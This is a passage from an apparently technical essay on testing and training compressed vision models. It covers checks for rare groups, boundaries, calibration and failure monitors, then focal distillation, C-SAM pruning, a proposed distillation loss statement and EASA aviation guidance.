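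2. **Rare groups.** The engineer lists the groups before testing, such as rare diseases, small pedestrians or a particular camera, and reports new failures for each, along with the number of cases. This is still necessary after using a method such as MedCore, whose variance term favours parts of the network that matter to only some datasets. The step reveals damage that an overall average hides. It can't detect harm to a group that the labels don't identify, and with 20 groups and a 5% significance level, about one will look worse by chance.

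3. **Boundaries.** Boundary F1 and HD95, reported separately for thin, hollow and compact objects, reveal loose outlines that Dice misses. They are only as precise as the labels. If two radiologists place an outline 3 pixels apart, the test can't say whether a 1-pixel change is an error. Comparing the two models' outlines directly shows how far they moved, but not which one is better.

4. **Calibration.** Pixel probabilities and predicted IoU need separate checks, on clean and shifted images. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) gives an example from DeiT-III, a vision transformer for classification. Pruned versions retrained on labels were more confident than the original at every sparsity up to 70%. Dividing their logits by one fitted temperature removed 60% to 81% of the difference between their predicted probabilities and the original's, so a simple correction fixed much of the change but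 not all of it. Good average calibration can still hide a small group of confident errors.

5. **The monitor.** The engineer refits the monitor, resets its threshold, and tests it together with the compressed model. The number that matters most is how many failures raise no alarm. If the monitor caught 210 of the original's 300 failures but catches only 190 of the compressed model's 310, silent failures rise from 90 to 120. That is an increase of a third, although total failures rose by only 3%. The engineer also has to count false alarms, since a monitor that flags every image misses nothing. This step can't show what the system does in conditions missing from the earlier ones.

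The engineer tests the monitor last because its threshold depends on the final masks and scores. If the engineer retrains the model because of poor boundaries in step 3, the results of steps 1 and 2 are out of date. Repeated fixes also fit the model to the test images, so some images should stay unused until the final run. That run should use the exact file that will be installed, on the hardware that will run it.

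### Training methods that try to prevent new failures

Ordinary distillation copies the teacher's mistakes as well as its correct answers. Yan and colleagues developed focal distillation, which gives extra weight to the training images that the old model gets right. With z for a network's logits, they add this term to the usual classification loss:

focal term = Σ over images (α + β · c) · ½ ‖z_new − z_old‖²

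Here c is 1 if the old model is right and 0 otherwise. The table shows the results of training a new ResNet-18 on ImageNet to replace an old one with an error rate of 30.24%.

| Training | α | β | Error rate (%) | Negative flip rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reference to the old model | 0 | 0 | 30.29 | 6.44 |
| Ordinary distillation | 1 | 0 | 31.12 | 3.90 |
| Copy only correct answers | 0 | 1 | 31.52 | 5.25 |
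| Focal distillation | 1 | 5 | 30.47 | 2.35 |

Focal distillation removed almost two-thirds of the new failures, with a small increase in total error. Raising β to 20 increased the flip rate to 6.94%, so the weighting needs some care. Both networks were the same size, and the old logits would probably be harder for a much smaller student to match.

The method also needs labels to identify the images that the teacher gets right, whereas MobileSAM's training uses no labels. SA-1B's masks would be of limited help because SAM generated most of them, so SAM would appear to be right almost everywhere when compared against them.

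He and Chen (2026), in *Towards Compact and Robust DNNs via Compression-aware Sharpness Minimization*, try to keep a network robust while pruning it. Their method, C-SAM, takes its name from sharpness-aware minimisation and has nothing to do with Segment Anything. Sharpness-aware minimisation looks for weights that can change slightly without raising the loss much. He and Chen argue that such a network may still be sensitive to pruning, which deletes connections outright. C-SAM therefore varies the pruning pattern itself during training:

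1. It trains the full network on ordinary images and altered versions of them.
2. It freezes the weights and gives each one a score between 0 and 1, based at first on the weight's size. It then adds random noise to the scores and adjusts them so that similar pruning patterns give similar predictions, on both original and altered images.
3. It removes the lowest-scoring weights in each layer and fine-tunes the rest.

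The second step uses a simple test of robustness. Let p₁ and p₂ be the two highest class probabilities for an image. The predicted class can't change if

largest change in any class probability < (p₁ − p₂)/2

For example, with probabilities of 0.7 and 0.2 the limit is 0.25, so the first probability stays above 0.45 and the second stays below it. C-SAM penalises changes that are large relative to this limit.

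He and Chen tested image classifiers on celebrity portraits (CelebA-HQ), flowers (Flowers-102) and corrupted CIFAR-10 images. They used generative models to alter the portraits and flowers, for instance by changing how much a person smiles. The table gives results for ResNet-18 with the larger of two sets of altered training images. Each cell shows ordinary accuracy in percent, followed by certified accuracy, which is the percentage of test images for which the method estimates at least a 99.9% chance that an altered version is still classified correctly.

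| Model | CelebA-HQ | Flowers-102 | CIFAR-10-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpruned | 83.8; 71 | 96.7; 81 | 93.3; 86 |
| 50% pruned by magnitude | 82.0; 66 | 87.9; 55 | 86.6; 56 |
| 50% pruned by C-SAM | 79.1; 74 | 96.3; 91 | 92.7; 82 |
| 70% pruned by C-SAM | 76.5; 63 | 96.7; 90 | 91.8; 67 |

C-SAM did much better than magnitude pruning on flowers and corrupted images. But on corrupted images it never matched the unpruned network's certified accuracy, and on portraits it lost almost 5 points of ordinary accuracy at 50% pruning. The abstract's figure of "up to 42%" improvement comes from comparing C-SAM with a magnitude-pruned GoogLeNet whose ordinary accuracy had fallen from 67% to 44%.

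Each certified score also comes from only 100 test images, so a score of 74% has a margin of error of about 9 points. This matters most for structured pruning. When He and Chen removed half of the channels, C-SAM beat DepGraph, an existing structured method, by 6 points on portraits, 6 on flowers and 3 on corrupted images. Chance could explain gaps of that size. C-SAM also scored lower than the unpruned network on portraits (66 against 71) and corrupted images (73 against 86).

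C-SAM might help a segmentation model cope with alterations the engineer can generate in advance. He and Chen's main results don't cover types of alteration absent from training. A version for segmentation would also need a different robustness test, because a mask has no single top class.

### Reporting what the student loses

Papers on distillation usually report how much of the teacher's main score the student keeps. *Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses* (Wang, 2026) argues that they should also report what the student loses. Many evaluations assume that a student with a similar score has kept the abilities that made the teacher reliable, which Wang calls the retention assumption. A similar score doesn't establish this, because it measures only some of the model's behaviour, on some inputs.

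Wang defines the loss of a particular ability as the average difference between teacher and student on inputs where that ability matters:

loss = average over stress inputs x of d(teacher's behaviour on x, student's behaviour on x)

For predicted IoU in fog, the stress inputs would be foggy images, the behaviour would be the gap between predicted and actual IoU, and d would measure how much that gap differs between the two models.

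Wang's evidence comes from many kinds of model. In one cited study of distilled models for computer code, accuracy tests missed up to 62% of the behavioural differences between student and teacher. Wang also groups 50 papers by the kind of evidence they provide, but chose them as illustrations, so the list doesn't show how often papers leave out losses.

The proposed remedy is a short Distillation Loss Statement. It gives the model's intended use, its main score, the other abilities that matter and how the developer tried to preserve them. It also lists the stress tests, the losses found or not measured, and the reasons for accepting them. A statement for EdgeSAM would include the 9-point drop with single clicks on SA-1K that Zhou and colleagues report. It would also have to list accuracy on corrupted images and the reliability of predicted IoU as unmeasured. The same format would work for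 pruning.

In response to objections, Wang argues that because distillation has always involved losses, developers should name the important ones. The extra tests take time, so a low-risk use may need only a brief statement. When a teacher is available only through its outputs, developers can still compare its behaviour with the student's. A student may also differ from its teacher because it corrects a mistake, so the statement should separate intended changes from harmful ones.

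I think enforcement is the weakest point. The statement sets no limits on acceptable losses, because Wang thinks those limits depend on the use. A developer could also complete the statement by marking every difficult item "not measured", though a buyer would then at least know which tests to run.

### Renewed verification in aviation guidance

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and the company Daedalean describe a W-shaped development process for machine learning. In this process, the developer trains a model and verifies the learning process, then implements the model and verifies the version that will run, called the inference model. EASA's first concept paper on machine learning, from December 2021, also has separate sections on implementing the trained model and verifying the inference model.

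Under this process, a developer who compresses a model after the first verification can't rely on that verification alone. Distillation produces newly trained weights, as does pruning followed by retraining, so the developer should presumably return to the training step and repeat both verifications. Storing existing weights in 8 bits looks more like implementation, so repeating only the second verification might be enough.

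EASA's updated concept paper of March 2024 lists complete and representative data, robustness and the absence of "unintended behaviour" among the challenges for machine learning. The images used for pruning or distillation also affect the model used in flight, so developers should be ready to justify them as they would the original training data.

These documents are not yet settled rules. EASA describes the 2024 paper as neither definitive nor detailed guidance, and expects to draw on industry standards, including ED-324/ARP6983 from a joint EUROCAE and SAE group. In November 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications on AI trustworthiness in response to the EU's AI Act. Its next concept paper was still a "Proposed Issue" when EASA (2026) summarised its work for aviation regulators in September. The corresponding document for road vehicles is ISO/PAS 8800, which covers the safety of AI.
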